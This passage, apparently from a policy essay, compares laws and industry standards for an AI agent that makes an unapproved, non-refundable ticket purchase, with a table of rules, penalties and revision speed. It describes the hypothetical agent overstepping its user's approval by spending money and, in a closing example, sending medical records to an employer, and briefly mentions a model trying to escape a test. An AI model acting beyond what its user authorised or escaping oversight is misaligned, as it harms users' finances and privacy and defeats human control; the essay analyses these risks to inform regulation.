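The state laws don't cover this because the agent's seller is too small and the model's developer has to plan only for catastrophes. It would take more than 1.1 million such purchases in a single incident to cause $1 billion in damage.

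In the EU, buying tickets is not a high-risk use, but under the draft guidelines the agent might count as high-risk if its maker advertises it for any office task, including screening job applicants. So whether the oversight rules apply to the purchase could depend on how the company describes the agent's other uses. Even if they did apply, a stop button would help only if the woman noticed before the agent paid. EU consumer law lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not tickets for events on a fixed date.

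In Britain, the rules for an AI agent depend on who sells it. If a bank sells an agent that makes payments, the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, and the bank could hardly claim that a mistaken payment was unforeseeable. A software company that sells one may be outside the FCA's rules altogether.

Contract and payment law were written for people, but they address the problem more directly. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts, under which the woman would have to honour the purchase unless the ticket seller knew or should have realised that the agent was acting in an unintended way. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it. American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a purchase by someone the cardholder trusted with the card may count as authorised. It's unclear how courts will apply that rule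 to software.

The three voluntary standards address the mistake itself, though the company could have ignored them all. An app that followed MCP's recommendation would have shown her the purchase and let her refuse it. Under the payments protocol, the agent would have had no signed approval to show the seller. Under Singapore's framework, the company would have required her approval for a payment she couldn't reverse.

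| Rules | Name this hazard? | Bind every company? | Can outsiders check? | Penalty | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | No | No, only the largest developers | Partly, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois | Slow, by statute |
| EU high-risk rules | Indirectly, through human oversight | No, only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Partly, since most companies assess themselves | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | Slow, for both the Act and its standards |
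| EU rules and code for frontier models | No | All developers of the most capable models | Yes, by the AI Office and outside evaluators | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | Fairly fast for the code |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes, as a poor outcome | No, only financial firms | Yes, by the FCA | Fines without a fixed limit, and compensation | Fast for guidance |
| American credit card law | Yes, but written with people in mind | All card issuers | Yes, when a customer disputes a payment | The issuer bears the loss above $50 | Slow |
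| Model Context Protocol | Yes, as an action nobody approved | No | Partly, by testing the app | None | Fast, with three revisions in about a year |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Yes | No, only those that adopt it | Yes, from the signed approval | None, unless contracts add one | Probably fast |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | No | Only if a company allows it | None | Fast |

Industry standards fit this purchase better than any of the AI laws. Engineers wrote the standards for software that uses tools and spends money, and they can change them in months. Singapore's framework shows that officials can also describe the hazard well when they write specifically for agents, so the standards' advantage may come partly from being written later and for a narrower subject.

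A rule that fits agents better doesn't necessarily prevent more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents would make 1,000 unauthorised purchases without any rules. An industry protocol that covers 40 percent of agents and stops 90 percent of their unauthorised purchases would prevent 360. A cruder law that requires a confirmation box might stop only 60 percent, because people click without reading, but if 90 percent of companies obeyed it, it would prevent 540. The law would also annoy many customers whose agents were working properly, which could outweigh the benefit if mistakes were rare.

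The laws have a clearer advantage over industry standards for catastrophic risks. Neither MCP nor the payments protocol would stop a model trying to escape from a test, since both are designed for agents that use the connections they have been given. SB 53 and the EU code at least require developers of the most capable models to plan for that danger, and the EU penalty is large enough to deter violations.

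Payment rules also show that liability for fraud can make companies adopt a technical standard without anyone inspecting each company. In 2015 the main American card networks changed their contracts so that a shop without a chip reader generally had to pay for fraud with counterfeit chip cards. Similarly, under EU payment law, a bank that doesn't require strong proof of identity usually bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. A legislature or a card network could likewise make the seller of an agent pay for any purchase that the seller can't show the customer approved. The seller would then have a reason to use signed approvals, and engineers could keep improving the method.

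This would be harder to do for the agent's emails. If the agent had sent the woman's medical records to her employer, no bank could have reversed the message, and no card network would have lost money or had a reason to write a better standard.
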